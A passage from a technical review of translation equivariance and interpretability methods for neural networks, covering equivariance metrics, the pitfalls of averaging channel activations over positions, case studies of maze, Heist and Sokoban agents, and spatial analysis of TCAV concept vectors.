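The researchers also measured the final outputs of 410 classifiers. More accurate networks tended to have lower errors, and convolutional networks and vision transformers of equal accuracy did not differ significantly. Larger models, more data and better training often reduced the error more than blurring before downsampling did. All networks had higher errors on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images, which were unlike anything in their training data.

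A transformer can score well on this measure despite the position signal its designers supply, because the measure concerns how the output responds to a tiny shift. This holds even if the transformer's internal features identify every patch's position, as Mannes and colleagues found.

### What a local measure cannot see

If the Lie derivative is zero for every image, the network is equivariant to shifts of any size. For real networks, where it is small but not zero, Gruver and colleagues call it "only a proxy for strict global equivariance". They found similar trends across networks with shifts of up to 10 pixels, but that is a small fraction of the width of a 224-pixel image.

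Small errors in the same direction can add up over distance. Suppose a detector's score alternately rises and falls by 0.1 as an object moves from pixel to pixel, and also drifts upward by 0.01 per pixel. The drift accounts for about 1% of the mean squared change, so it barely affects a local measure. After 100 pixels, the drift has raised the score by 1, while the alternating changes have cancelled out. Borders can easily produce this kind of slow change.

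A local measure can also miss abrupt changes that affect few locations, such as the traffic-light detector's blind band. A tiny shift may make little difference well inside or outside such a band, so the average over a dataset depends on how many objects lie near the band's edge.

A single score for an entire network can even rank networks in the wrong order. Imamura and colleagues adapted the LEE to networks that separate the instruments in music recordings, using changes in sampling rate instead of shifts. Networks that scored as more robust lost more quality at unfamiliar sampling rates. When the researchers measured only the component that decides which sounds belong to which instrument, networks that scored as more robust lost less quality. The task and transformation differ from those considered here, but the result is a good reason to measure the layer of interest and not just the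 output.

Schlesinger and colleagues report another failure, in a test with rotated sets of points. A normalized version of the LEE gave its best score to an untrained network, whose output hardly depended on the input, and its worst to a network that was equivariant by design. The measure penalized any change in the features under rotation, but the equivariant network's features were supposed to change in an orderly way.

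### SEIS

In *SEIS* (Subspace-based Equivariance and Invariance Scores), Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) proposed testing whether a linear map can turn the features of the original image into those of the transformed image. This measure can be used without knowing how the features should change.

The method treats each grid position as a variable and each combination of image and channel as an observation. A layer with 8 × 8 cells and 256 channels therefore has 64 variables, and 100 images provide 25,600 observations. For the original and the transformed images, the method keeps the main directions that account for 99% of the variance. It then uses canonical correlation analysis to find pairs of weighted sums, one from each set, that correlate as strongly as possible.

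The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. It is close to 1 if the spatial information survives, even if it has moved to other positions. The invariance score also requires the two sums in a pair to have similar weights:

S_inv = average over pairs i of ρ_i · |cos(w_i, v_i)|,

where ρ_i is the correlation, and w_i and v_i are the two lists of weights.

Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and compared its features for original and slightly transformed test images. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose with depth from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data. In a separate comparison, training on transformed images raised both scores in deep layers. In the deepest layer, equivariance rose from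 about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from 0.28 to 0.41.

These figures come from transformations that combined rotations of up to 15 degrees, changes in size of up to 10% and shifts of up to 5%, which is only 1.6 pixels in these images, so they don't isolate the effect of translation. Later layers also have larger cells, so the same movement covers a smaller part of a cell, and this alone could raise the invariance score.

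A layer can also have a high equivariance score without treating positions alike. Suppose a border halves every channel's activations in the leftmost column. A detector then responds less to the same content there, which an interpreter would want to know. But a linear map can undo the halving, so the score could remain at 1.

The equivariance score does not measure how little a network relies on absolute position. When Lin and colleagues removed the position signal from a vision transformer, its average score fell from 0.56 to 0.47. The network hadn't been trained without the signal, so its features may have deteriorated.

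Conversely, Schlesinger and colleagues found that SEIS gives low scores when a transformation moves information between channels in an orderly way. Shifts can do this too. If one channel of a stride-two layer copies the odd cells of a row and another copies the even cells, a shift by one cell swaps the two channels' contents. No information is lost, but neither channel responds to the same content everywhere. For an analyst who wants to name each channel, the plain equivariance error is the better test because it counts this swap as a failure.

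### Stable predictions and disordered features

Checking whether a classifier's prediction changes is much easier than comparing its features. But the features can change a great deal without changing the prediction, which stays the same as long as the same class keeps the highest score.

In a November 2026 study, Hölzl and colleagues rotated images by quarter-turns, which rearrange the pixels of a square image without interpolation. They then measured how much of the change in a network's features a linear map could explain, and how often the prediction stayed the same.

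| Network | Predictions unchanged | Feature change explained |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 28% |
| ConvNeXt trained on rotated images | 90% | 37% |
| ConvNeXt with built-in rotation equivariance | 69% | 96% |

Training on rotated images made predictions much more stable but did little to make the features change predictably with rotation. In the network with built-in equivariance, the features changed almost entirely predictably, but the predictions were less stable because the final layer had separate weights for each orientation and could give different answers when the image was rotated.

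Stable predictions can still be wrong. In the study's main experiments, training ConvNeXt on rotated images lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine datasets.

These results concern rotation. A convolutional network shares weights across positions but not across orientations, so one would expect its features to change more predictably when the input shifts than when it rotates. The gap between the two measures still matters for shifts, because a network trained on shifted images could also learn to produce stable outputs without processing all positions alike internally.

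### Learning invariance and losing it again

Biscione and Bowers showed that training can produce invariance that the architecture lacks. They used an invariance metric that compares the features in a network's second-to-last layer:

I = (T − U)/(1 − U).

T is the average cosine similarity between the features of the same object in two places, and U is the average similarity for different objects in those places. If T is 0.95 and U is 0.5, the metric is 0.9. If U is 0.94, the metric drops to 0.17, because the features hardly differ between objects. Correcting for U was necessary because some untrained networks gave nearly the same features for every image.

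For untrained networks, the metric was below 0.2 in almost all cases. Once the networks were trained on objects placed all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 on datasets they had never seen. They had therefore learned something about shifts that applied to new kinds of objects.

The same objects had to appear in many places during training. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. The training images covered the entire canvas, but the network did not learn to recognize letters outside the areas where they had appeared.

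Further training could undo the invariance. The researchers trained networks to at least 95% accuracy on images of 3D objects placed all over the canvas, then continued training with the same objects in a single place. When they tested the networks on the whole canvas again, average accuracy had fallen to 79.56%. The invariance metric also fell on average, so the features themselves had changed.

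Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. The loss was smaller when the new task was simple. A network trained first on letters all over the canvas and then on digits in one place still recognized the digits across the canvas with 96.8% accuracy.

Many networks in use are fine-tuned from a published model on images that may show objects in only a few places, such as X-rays or photos of products on a conveyor belt. A shift test on the original model is then weak evidence about the fine-tuned one, so an analyst should repeat the test on the exact version being studied.

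## How averaging a channel over positions misleads

A shift test can reveal that a channel responds differently to the same content in different places. Many analyses would miss this because they average each channel over all positions. How much of the difference the average hides depends on how position affects the activations.

### Content, position and their interaction

The activation of one channel for image x at position p can be written as a sum of three terms:

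a(x, p) = c(x, p) + b(p) + i(x, p).

The content term c is the response that an ideal, equivariant detector would give to whatever surrounds p. The position term b is the same for every image, like the rim that appears when the input is all zeros. The interaction i is the rest, for example the amount by which a dog detector responds less to dogs near the border. Yang and colleagues split the output of vision transformers in a similar way. Averaging over all positions gives

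mean of a = mean of c + mean of b + mean of i.

If an object moves but stays in view, the mean of c doesn't change. The mean of b is constant for a given network and image size. The mean of i depends on where the object is.

Suppose a channel has an 8 × 8 map whose 28 border cells equal 2 for every image, and an object adds 1 to each of nine cells. The border contributes 28 × 2/64 = 0.875 to the mean and the object contributes 9/64 ≈ 0.14, so most of the mean does not depend on the image. The table shows what happens when the same object appears in a larger image.

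| Map size | Border cells | Border's contribution | Object's contribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 28 | 0.875 | 0.141 | 1.016 |
| 16 × 16 | 60 | 0.469 | 0.035 | 0.504 |
| 32 × 32 | 124 | 0.242 | 0.009 | 0.251 |

The mean halves each time the width doubles, although the channel responds to the object in the same way. Enlarging the object along with the image doesn't keep the mean constant. On the 16 × 16 map, the object would then cover 36 cells and contribute 0.141 again, but the mean would still fall from 1.016 to 0.609 because of the border.

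Increasing a ResNet's input width by one pixel, from 224 to 225, enlarges its last map from 7 × 7 to 8 × 8 cells. If the border values stayed the same, the border's contribution would fall from 0.98 to 0.875, a change almost as large as the object's entire contribution.

### What a comparison removes

The position term cancels when an analyst compares two images of the same size. On the 8 × 8 map, the mean is 1.016 with the object and 0.875 without it, so the object contributes 0.141. Ranking images of equal size by one channel's mean is therefore safe if position only adds a constant.

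Ranking channels by their means is less safe. Suppose a second channel has no border effect and adds 5 to each of the object's nine cells. Its mean is 45/64 = 0.70, so it ranks below the first channel, even though it responds to the object five times as strongly. Subtracting each channel's mean for an image without the object corrects the ranking.

An interaction doesn't cancel, and rectification can easily create one. Suppose a channel's value before rectification is 0 inside the map and −2 at the border, and the object again adds 1 to nine cells. Inside the map, the object's cells keep their value of 1 after rectification. At the border, the values are −2 without the object and −1 with it, so rectification sets every cell to 0 in both cases.

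| Location of the 3 × 3 object | Cells on the border | Mean without object | Mean with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the map | 0 | 0 | 0.141 |
| Against one edge | 3 | 0 | 0.094 |
| In a corner | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |

The object changes the channel's mean more than twice as much in the interior of the map as in a corner. Subtracting the mean for an image without the object leaves both values unchanged, because that mean is 0. An analyst who saw only these means could conclude that the object was smaller or fainter in the corner.

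Effects of opposite sign are harder to notice because they can cancel in an average. In a network with a flattened head, the final layer could add 0.5 to a class score for every active cell in the left half of a channel's map and subtract 0.5 for every active cell in the right half. For an object that activates nine cells, switching the channel off would lower the score by 4.5 points if the object is on the left and raise it by 4.5 if it is on the right. If half the test images have the object on each side, the average change is zero, and the channel seems to have no effect. Scoring the two halves separately avoids this, and averaging the absolute changes would at least show that the channel has an effect. Signed scores can also cancel when an analyst adds them up over the tokens of a text.

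Averaging is a better choice when the network itself averages. If a classifier uses global average pooling, the channel means fully determine its output, so any border effect in the means is also in the output. The game-playing networks below instead feed their last convolutional maps into fully connected layers with a separate weight for every cell.

### Estimating the terms from data

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, calculate a similar decomposition for language models. They write the list of activations at token position t of text c as

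h[c, t] = μ + pos[t] + ctx[c] + resid[c, t].

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions, pos[t] is the mean at position t minus μ, and ctx[c] is the mean of text c minus μ. The residual is what remains. The formula has the same form as a two-way analysis of variance, a standard method for separating the effects of two factors.

Averaging over positions leaves μ + ctx[c], because pos and resid each sum to zero over the positions of a text by construction. This average still includes effects of position, though it can seem to remove them. The average of any fixed border effect is part of μ, and the average of any interaction over one input is part of ctx. If the method were applied to the rectified channel above, the image with the object in the corner would have a lower ctx than the image with the object inside, even though their content is identical.

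The residual isn't a clean measure of interaction either, especially in images. An object that covers nine of 64 cells contributes little to the image's mean, so most of an ordinary, equivariant response to it ends up in the residual. To separate that response from interaction, an analyst has to show the network the same content at several positions, as in a shift test.

The position term can be large. Song and Zhong divided its size by that of all activations after subtracting μ, and averaged this ratio over layers. On web text, the average was 0.84 for GPT-2, an early language model, and 0.14 for the newer Llama 2. They also fed random tokens to another model, BLOOM, and found that the position term kept its smooth, simple structure. Random tokens have no typical order, so this structure doesn't depend on where certain words tend to appear.

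### A channel that seems to mean "go up"

Several researchers have interpreted a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network learned through rewards for successful play (reinforcement learning), and during training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignores it and heads for the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge.

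*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* looks for the cause of this behaviour in the last convolutional layer. Its author made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up in one and right in the other, and searched for channels whose activations differed strongly between them. Channel 121 stood out. The author summed its activations over all positions, which gives the mean times the number of positions. Across the two mazes and their rotations, the sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two cases where the cheese was up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

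In random mazes like those in training, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. With the cheese elsewhere, this no longer held. The author then selected 25 × 25 mazes in which the sum was above 30 and the mouse stood where the two routes diverge. The mouse still went up in about 95% of them, but going up usually led to the corner and not to the cheese. Channel 73 behaved in nearly the same way for the direction right:

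| Mazes with a channel 73 sum above 30 | Cheese as in training | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Going right leads to the cheese | 98% | 33% |
| The mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |

According to the paper, the difference between the two columns is somewhat exaggerated, because the routes tend to diverge closer to the cheese when it is placed as in training. Even so, a high sum predicts the mouse's next move much more reliably than the direction of the cheese.

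Switching off channel 121 changed the mouse's behaviour. In 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up rarely helps, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel set to zero and 40% of the time with the original network. In 15.7% of all the mazes it succeeded only with the channel off, and in 3.5% it succeeded only with the original network.

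The author also considered whether the sum hides a spatial pattern. The only one they found was that high values are confined to the area around the mouse, and they didn't think this mattered. But this pattern makes the sum easier to trust, because if only a few cells near the mouse are active, adding up the whole map gives nearly the same result as reading the map at the mouse's location.

But the check doesn't show whether the channel works the same way everywhere. Its activation could be higher when the mouse is in one part of the image, and the fully connected layers could give the same activation different effects in different places. Switching off the whole channel for an entire game can't reveal these differences because the result combines all the places the mouse visits, but sorting the sums and the mouse's moves by location would reveal them.

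### Where the maze agent could get position from

A network can prefer the top-right corner of a maze without using absolute position, because the corner is visible in its input. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found a bias toward the top right in a network trained on mazes, along with features for walls and pathways. A network with such features could locate the corner by detecting how the maze's outer walls meet, even if every layer were equivariant.

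Several other cues are available. Every maze lies on a 25 × 25 grid, and the squares around a smaller maze contain visible padding, which is part of the image, unlike zero padding. The maze generator also leaves a regular pattern, in which squares with two even coordinates are always corridors and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. The network receives this grid as a 64 × 64 pixel image, so each square is 2.56 pixels wide and its appearance depends on how it lines up with the pixels. The channel 121 analysis doesn't distinguish any of these cues from zero padding or from the separate weights in the fully connected layers.

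A shift test could separate some of these possibilities. An analyst could take a small maze with padding on all sides and move it within the image by multiples of four pixels, which shifts the network's 16 × 16 maps by whole cells. If the mouse's preference depended on the maze's own walls, its behaviour shouldn't change. If it did change, the analyst could replace the convolutional layers' zero padding and see whether the change disappeared.

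### What the mean misses when a channel tracks a location

Mini and colleagues kept the spatial maps in their own analysis. About halfway through the same network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose positive activations mark the location of the cheese. In channel 55, the positive patch moves across the 16 × 16 map when the cheese moves in the maze, roughly as it should in an equivariant channel. Averaging over positions therefore hides almost all of the channel's most useful information, the cheese's location, because the mean hardly changes when the patch moves.

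The researchers tested this reading by replacing the activations of the 11 channels with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the point where the routes diverge changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The 11% shows that the channels carry something besides the cheese's location. Setting a single cell of channel 55 to 5.5 often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze.

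This intervention worked better for some target squares than for others. Mini and colleagues measured its effect by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the moves that lead directly to the target square. On 13 × 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 over all target squares for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all 11 channels together. Their maps show that the probability falls as the target gets farther from the path to the top-right corner.

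The effect of the same activation therefore depends on its position. This may be because the later layers break translation symmetry, or because the mouse's general preference for the corner competes with any other target. The mouse also ignores real cheese more often when the cheese is far from the corner. Either way, the average of 0.647 does not show this pattern, and an analyst needs the map to know where the intervention is likely to fail.

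### The Heist agent's negative regions

In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, which open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers to play it and began by analysing channel means. They built a T-shaped maze and recorded the activations at every step of four games, one with each key in the target location and one with the gem there.

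They found that the same channels were active for all four targets, with no separate channels for each. A channel's mean rose and fell during the game in much the same way for every target, but at different levels. The average correlation between targets was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. The obvious interpretation was that a channel represents the current target by how strongly it is active.

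An intervention seemed to confirm this. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unmodified agent went for the blue key first in 93% of games. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%.

The spatial maps were more informative. In some channels, regions of strongly negative activation followed the corridors to places where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected a key, the activation around that key rose to nearly zero. In one channel of the fourth layer, the mean activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

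A mean of −12.6 could come from a map with that value in every cell or from one with −25.2 in half its cells and 0 in the rest. In the first case, a rise in the mean would suggest the channel had become less active everywhere. In the second, it could mean some of the negative regions had vanished while the others stayed the same. The maps support the second reading, at least for changes during a game.

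As a test, the researchers set the activations to zero in the regions around three of the four arms. The maze didn't change, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it always went to the remaining arm. When they moved the keys and the gem to different arms, the agent still avoided the altered regions, whichever object was there. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior. Adding a constant to every cell can't provide this evidence, because it changes the mean and the activations at every location together.

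The spatial reading doesn't explain everything. In the T-shaped maze, the means differed even though the target was in the same place all four times, which left the same area still to be visited. The depth of the negative regions probably depends on the object too, which would make the original idea about activation strength partly right. The researchers explain the effect of the added constant by noting that activations are less negative late in the game, so raising them makes the network behave as if it had already collected the first key. This fits the switch to the green key. But the red key comes last, and the agent chose it when they lowered the activations in the fourth layer or raised them by 0.3 in the second. The researchers say they aren't sure why.

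A perfectly equivariant channel could be negative wherever there is something left to collect, and its mean would rise in the same way as the game went on, so none of this shows that the network breaks translation symmetry. The researchers were misled at first because averaging over positions discarded the map, which can happen in a network with no border effects.

### Sparse autoencoders with shared weights

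The Heist researchers also asked whether each channel was a mixture of several simpler features, one for each target. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 1 × 1 convolutions, which process every cell separately. In a typical SAE of this kind, the features s and the reconstruction ẑ of the channel values z at position p are

s[p] = σ(W z[p] + e), ẑ[p] = D s[p] + d,

where σ sets negative or small values to zero. The learned weights W and D and the constants e and d are the same at every position. The researchers used four times as many features as channels and trained five SAEs for each of two layers. With the reconstructed activations in place of the originals, the network kept practically all of its performance.

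The SAE features behaved much like the channels. Their activation levels differed between stages of the game, and a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects. The researchers concluded that the network doesn't have separate features for separate targets.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the SAE shares some limitations of the original analysis. It receives only one cell at a time, so it can't distinguish a negative cell in a large region from one in a small region. The region's size is visible only in the map of a feature's activations, and averaging the feature over positions discards it. Redirecting the agent with a single feature also usually required setting it well above the 99.9th percentile of its normal activations, where the network may behave differently than in ordinary play.

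Border effects would also cause problems for an SAE with shared weights. If the border adds the same vector v to every cell next to it, the input to the features changes by W v there. Some features may then become active because of the border rather than the content, or the SAE may learn a separate feature for the border. An analyst can spot both by looking at where a feature is active, but not from its mean. The Heist study doesn't report a test for this.

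### Reading a Sokoban network the same way at every square

Treating all positions alike has worked well for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It is a recurrent convolutional network, which keeps its activations from one step of the game to the next. It applies its three layers, of 32 channels each, three times per move.

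The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 represent the planned paths of the boxes or the agent. For instance, a high activation of a "box right" channel at a square means that a box there will be pushed right. The channel has the same label at every square, but its activation must be read at a particular square, so this analysis shares labels across positions without averaging activations over them.

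The filters between these channels are also easy to interpret. Some copy an activation to the next square in the channel's direction, much like the filter in the earlier example that moved a pulse by one cell. This copying extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other filters pass activations from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. Walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it.

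Taufeeque and colleagues tested these readings by intervening on the network. Erasing the stored activations of the 59 path channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the box and agent channels to cause a different move succeeded in 88.1% of cases. They also found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks with different random starting weights.

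The explanation is incomplete. The researchers could not label 21 channels, and their descriptions of the agent's channels correlated with the actual activations at only about 0.51 on average. They also report that moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the network's plan for no apparent reason.

The network's success on some larger boards is good evidence that its planning doesn't depend on absolute position. All the training boards had 10 × 10 squares, so no square was more than four steps from the outermost row or column. In an earlier paper on the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) replaced the fully connected layers, which accept only one board size, with probes that use the same weights at every square. The network then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions.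 In the later paper, multiplying by 1.2 the filter weights that update the network's memory allowed it to solve one level enlarged to 40 × 40 squares. A mechanism that relied on a nearby edge would be unlikely to work in the middle of such a board.

The 2024 paper also contains a case where averaging loses very little. Probes with access to the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the network's estimate of its future reward, depending on the layer. Probes with only the channel means explained 95.2% to 99.5%, while probes on single squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers suspect that the successful probes count the squares the agent will visit, and a mean preserves a count as long as the board size stays the same.

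### How the Sokoban analysis treats the edges

Sokoban is a favourable case for assuming that a channel means the same thing at every position. Each square of the board is one pixel of the input, and the maps keep the size of the board throughout, so downsampling can't cause errors. The outermost squares are always walls, so no box or agent ever stands at the edge. Walls are also black, so in the first layer's input the zeros beyond the edge are identical to more wall.

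The designers also gave the network an explicit signal for the edge, to keep border effects from disturbing its memory. They added a 12 × 12 input channel with ones around the outside and zeros inside, which the layers' 3 × 3 filters process without padding. A filter covers three of the ones at the side of the board, five in a corner, and none elsewhere. The network can therefore learn a constant correction for the edge squares, which is a position term like b(p).

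The 2025 paper mentions this channel in an appendix but leaves it out of the equations "for brevity". It also combines the first two 4 × 4 filters and a later 3 × 3 filter into a single 9 × 9 filter, to show which objects on the board start a path. The paper notes that this step is valid only "up to edge effects", which is a large exception because a 9 × 9 window fits inside a 10 × 10 board in only four places. The combined filter can be accurate at other squares, but the paper doesn't measure how much it differs from the real network near the edge.

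Taufeeque and colleagues did correct for one spatial irregularity. Many channels mark the right path but place it one or two squares away from its true location. They estimated a fixed offset for each channel by trying shifts of up to two squares in each direction, and found that 71 of the 96 channels had one. A constant offset is compatible with equivariance because the activations still move with the content, but an analyst who ignored it would assign activations to the wrong squares. The SAEs in the 2024 paper, which process one square at a time, had the same problem, and some of their features for targets appeared one square away from the targets.

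A few channels seem to behave differently at certain positions. In their notes, the researchers mention one channel whose activations on the outer walls increase steadily during a game, and another that responds to the wall at the bottom right. They also noticed that in a third channel, from the last layer, the activation at a single square, (8, 9), stays at a constant negative value for the first half of a game and then rises steadily. They tentatively suggest that it tracks time or expected reward. The fully connected layers have separate weights for this square and could use it to track time, but on a board of 100 squares, a change of 1 in its activation would move the channel's mean by only 0.01.

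## Concept vectors: sharing weights over positions or keeping them separate

A concept activation vector can have a separate weight for each channel at every position, or one weight per channel that applies at all positions. Shared weights can pick out stripes, but only separate weights can pick out stripes specifically on the left of an image. One study uses separate weights to test whether a network is translation invariant, and another recommends removing them.

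### From a feature map to a TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced concept vectors with separate weights for each position. To make one for stripes, an analyst runs striped images and random images through a network and records one layer's activations. The analyst flattens each image's maps into one list and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's weights form the concept vector v, which has 100,352 entries for a 7 × 7 map with 2,048 channels.

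Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures whether a class score depends on the concept. Let z be the activations for one image and h(z) the class score that the remaining layers calculate from them. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

S(z, v) = lim_{ε→0} [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = Σ_p g[p] · v[p],

where g[p] is the gradient at cell p, meaning how strongly the score responds to a small change in each channel there. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If adding a little "stripes" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

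Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector with different random images, typically 500 times, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so it is unreliable when they are close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that a concept vector's variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, but that the score can remain unstable however large N is. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain that tiny errors in the vector still flip the sign of the sensitivity. They replace the count with a smooth function, so a sensitivity of zero contributes one half.

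### The spatial norm

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, developed a way to see which positions a vector relies on. They reshape v to height × width × channels and calculate the length of the list of channel weights at each cell:

spatial norm at p = ‖v[p]‖ = √(Σ_c v[p, c]²).

Where this is close to zero, the gradient has almost no influence on S, so the TCAV score ignores that part of the map.

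They tried this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of 256 × 256 pixel images that each contain four objects with different shapes, colours and textures. For each concept they fitted 30 vectors, each with the same concept images but different random images. When red objects could appear anywhere, the average spatial norm was about the same at every cell. When all the red objects in the concept images were on the left, the norm was high on the left and low on the right.

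They couldn't choose an object's location in ImageNet photographs, so they greyed out either the middle or the edges. The norms of the resulting vectors for stripes again followed the visible region.

With ordinary striped images, each individual vector from a late layer of a ResNet had its own uneven spatial pattern, and only the average over vectors was flat. Nicolson and colleagues describe this as spatial dependencies that cancel out. The vectors differed only in their random images, so the unevenness is probably mostly sampling noise, as expected when fitting so many weights. An analyst looking at one vector could easily mistake this noise for a real dependence on position in the network.

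A flat norm doesn't show that the weights are the same everywhere, because it gives only the length of each list of weights. Here are three vectors for a map with two cells and two channels:

| Weights, left cell | Weights, right cell | Spatial norms | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 5 and 0 | 50% |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 and 5 | 100% |
| (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 5 and 5 | 0% |

The last vector responds to opposite things on the two sides, yet its norms are as flat as those of the second. The two differ in their shared part, which is the number of cells times the squared length of the average v[p], divided by the sum of the squared norms. Noise lowers this figure, so it is best to average the vectors over many runs before calculating it. It is also better to average the vectors before taking their norms, because norms can't be negative and averaging them evens out the noise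 without removing it.

Nicolson and colleagues also applied the spatial norm to a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to recognize melanoma. For the concept "dark borders" (blacked-out rectangles at the edge of a photograph), the norm was high only at the top, which suggested that the borders in the concept images were mostly there. Randomly flipping the images made the vectors more accurate but made the norms only slightly more even.

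If the input was 224 pixels wide, the ResNet's uneven padding may explain the remaining asymmetry. A reasonable first check would be to repeat the analysis at 225 pixels, with new flips and new concept images.

### Striped triangles on the left

Nicolson and colleagues next tested whether the class score depends on where a concept appears. They trained a network on a version of Elements in which some classes depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, TCAV scores were high for the general stripe and triangle vectors, and for vectors trained on stripes or triangles on the left. Scores for vectors trained on stripes or triangles on the right often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. They concluded that the network is not translation invariant for these concepts.

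The first of their argument's two conditions is that the concept's location affects the layer's activations, so that some function could recover the location from them. A perfectly equivariant layer meets this condition because its active cells move with the object. Left-specific and right-specific vectors are therefore possible even in an ideal convolutional network, so their spatial norms are not evidence of broken symmetry.

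The second condition is that the output responds differently to different cells. This is where the evidence has to come from, but a difference in TCAV scores isn't enough to establish it. Suppose a layer has one channel and two cells, with activations L and R, and the remaining layers calculate

h = max(0, L − 1) + max(0, R − 1).

This score treats the cells identically. An object on the left gives the activations (3, 0), an object on the right gives (0, 3), and both score 2. But for an object on the left, the gradient is (1, 0), because a small increase in R isn't enough to lift it above 1.

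| Vector | S, object on the left | S, object on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Left-specific (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Right-specific (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If all the class's images have the object on the left, the left-specific vector gets a TCAV score of 1. Noise will make the right-specific vector something like (0.1, 1) in one run and (−0.1, 1) in the next, so its sensitivity is slightly positive in some runs and slightly negative in others. Its TCAV score is then 1 or 0, and averages about 0.5 over many runs. A score that treats both sides alike can produce the pattern that Nicolson and colleagues found just because of where the objects are in the test images.

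Their conclusion about the Elements network is still correct, for a simpler reason. They trained their networks to more than 99.99% accuracy on the training images, which a translation-invariant network could not reach because it could not distinguish "on the left" from "on the right". The network ends in average pooling and one fully connected layer. If the pooling covers the whole map, the final layer has no separate weights for left and right, so the information about the side must come from the convolutional layers, most likely from their borders. The experiment is a useful check that the vectors can detect a known dependence on position, but it doesn't show that a similar difference in another network has the same cause.

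In an appendix, Nicolson and colleagues show ImageNet classes, including anemone fish, for which the "edges" and "middle" versions of at least one concept have TCAV scores on opposite sides of the random baseline. They chose these classes as examples, so the results don't indicate how common such differences are. The gradient in the middle of a photograph can also differ from the gradient at the edges even if the network treats all positions alike, because the main object is usually in the middle.

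The appendix also includes a vision transformer fine-tuned on the location-dependent Elements classes. Its scores differed between left and right too, but much less than a ResNet-50's.

### What the later layers allow

If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the probed layer, the gradient is the same at every cell and for every image. The sensitivity becomes

S = w · (mean over p of v[p]),

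where w contains the final layer's weights for the class. Position can't affect how the output uses this layer, so any difference between a left-specific and a right-specific vector must come from the vectors themselves. S is also the same for all images, which makes every TCAV score exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left out the last convolutional layer for this reason.

One block earlier in ResNet-50, the map has 7 × 7 cells, and the only later filter wider than one cell is a padded 3 × 3 convolution. The gradient at each of the nine central cells depends in the same way on the 5 × 5 cells centered on it, so padding can make the output respond differently to the same local pattern only in the outer two rings of cells. In a network with a flattened head, such as VGG16, the response to the same pattern can differ at every cell.

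A better test moves the concept vector along with the image content. If the remaining layers are translation invariant, so that h(T z) = h(z) for a shift T, then

S(T z, T v) = lim_{ε→0} [h(T(z + εv)) − h(T z)] / ε = lim_{ε→0} [h(z + εv) − h(z)] / ε = S(z, v).

In the two-cell example, the left-specific vector for an object on the left and the right-specific vector for an object on the right both give 1. If the two values differ in a real network, the layers after the probed one treat the two positions differently. For this test, it is better to shift the activations than the image, because shifting the image would also introduce equivariance errors from the layers before the probed one.

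### The case for shared weights

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, recommend vectors whose weights are the same at every position. If α_c is the weight for channel c, then

v · z = Σ_c α_c · (Σ_p z[p, c]),

so fitting such a vector only requires each channel's sum over positions. In the earlier example, this reduces the number of weights from 100,352 to 2,048.

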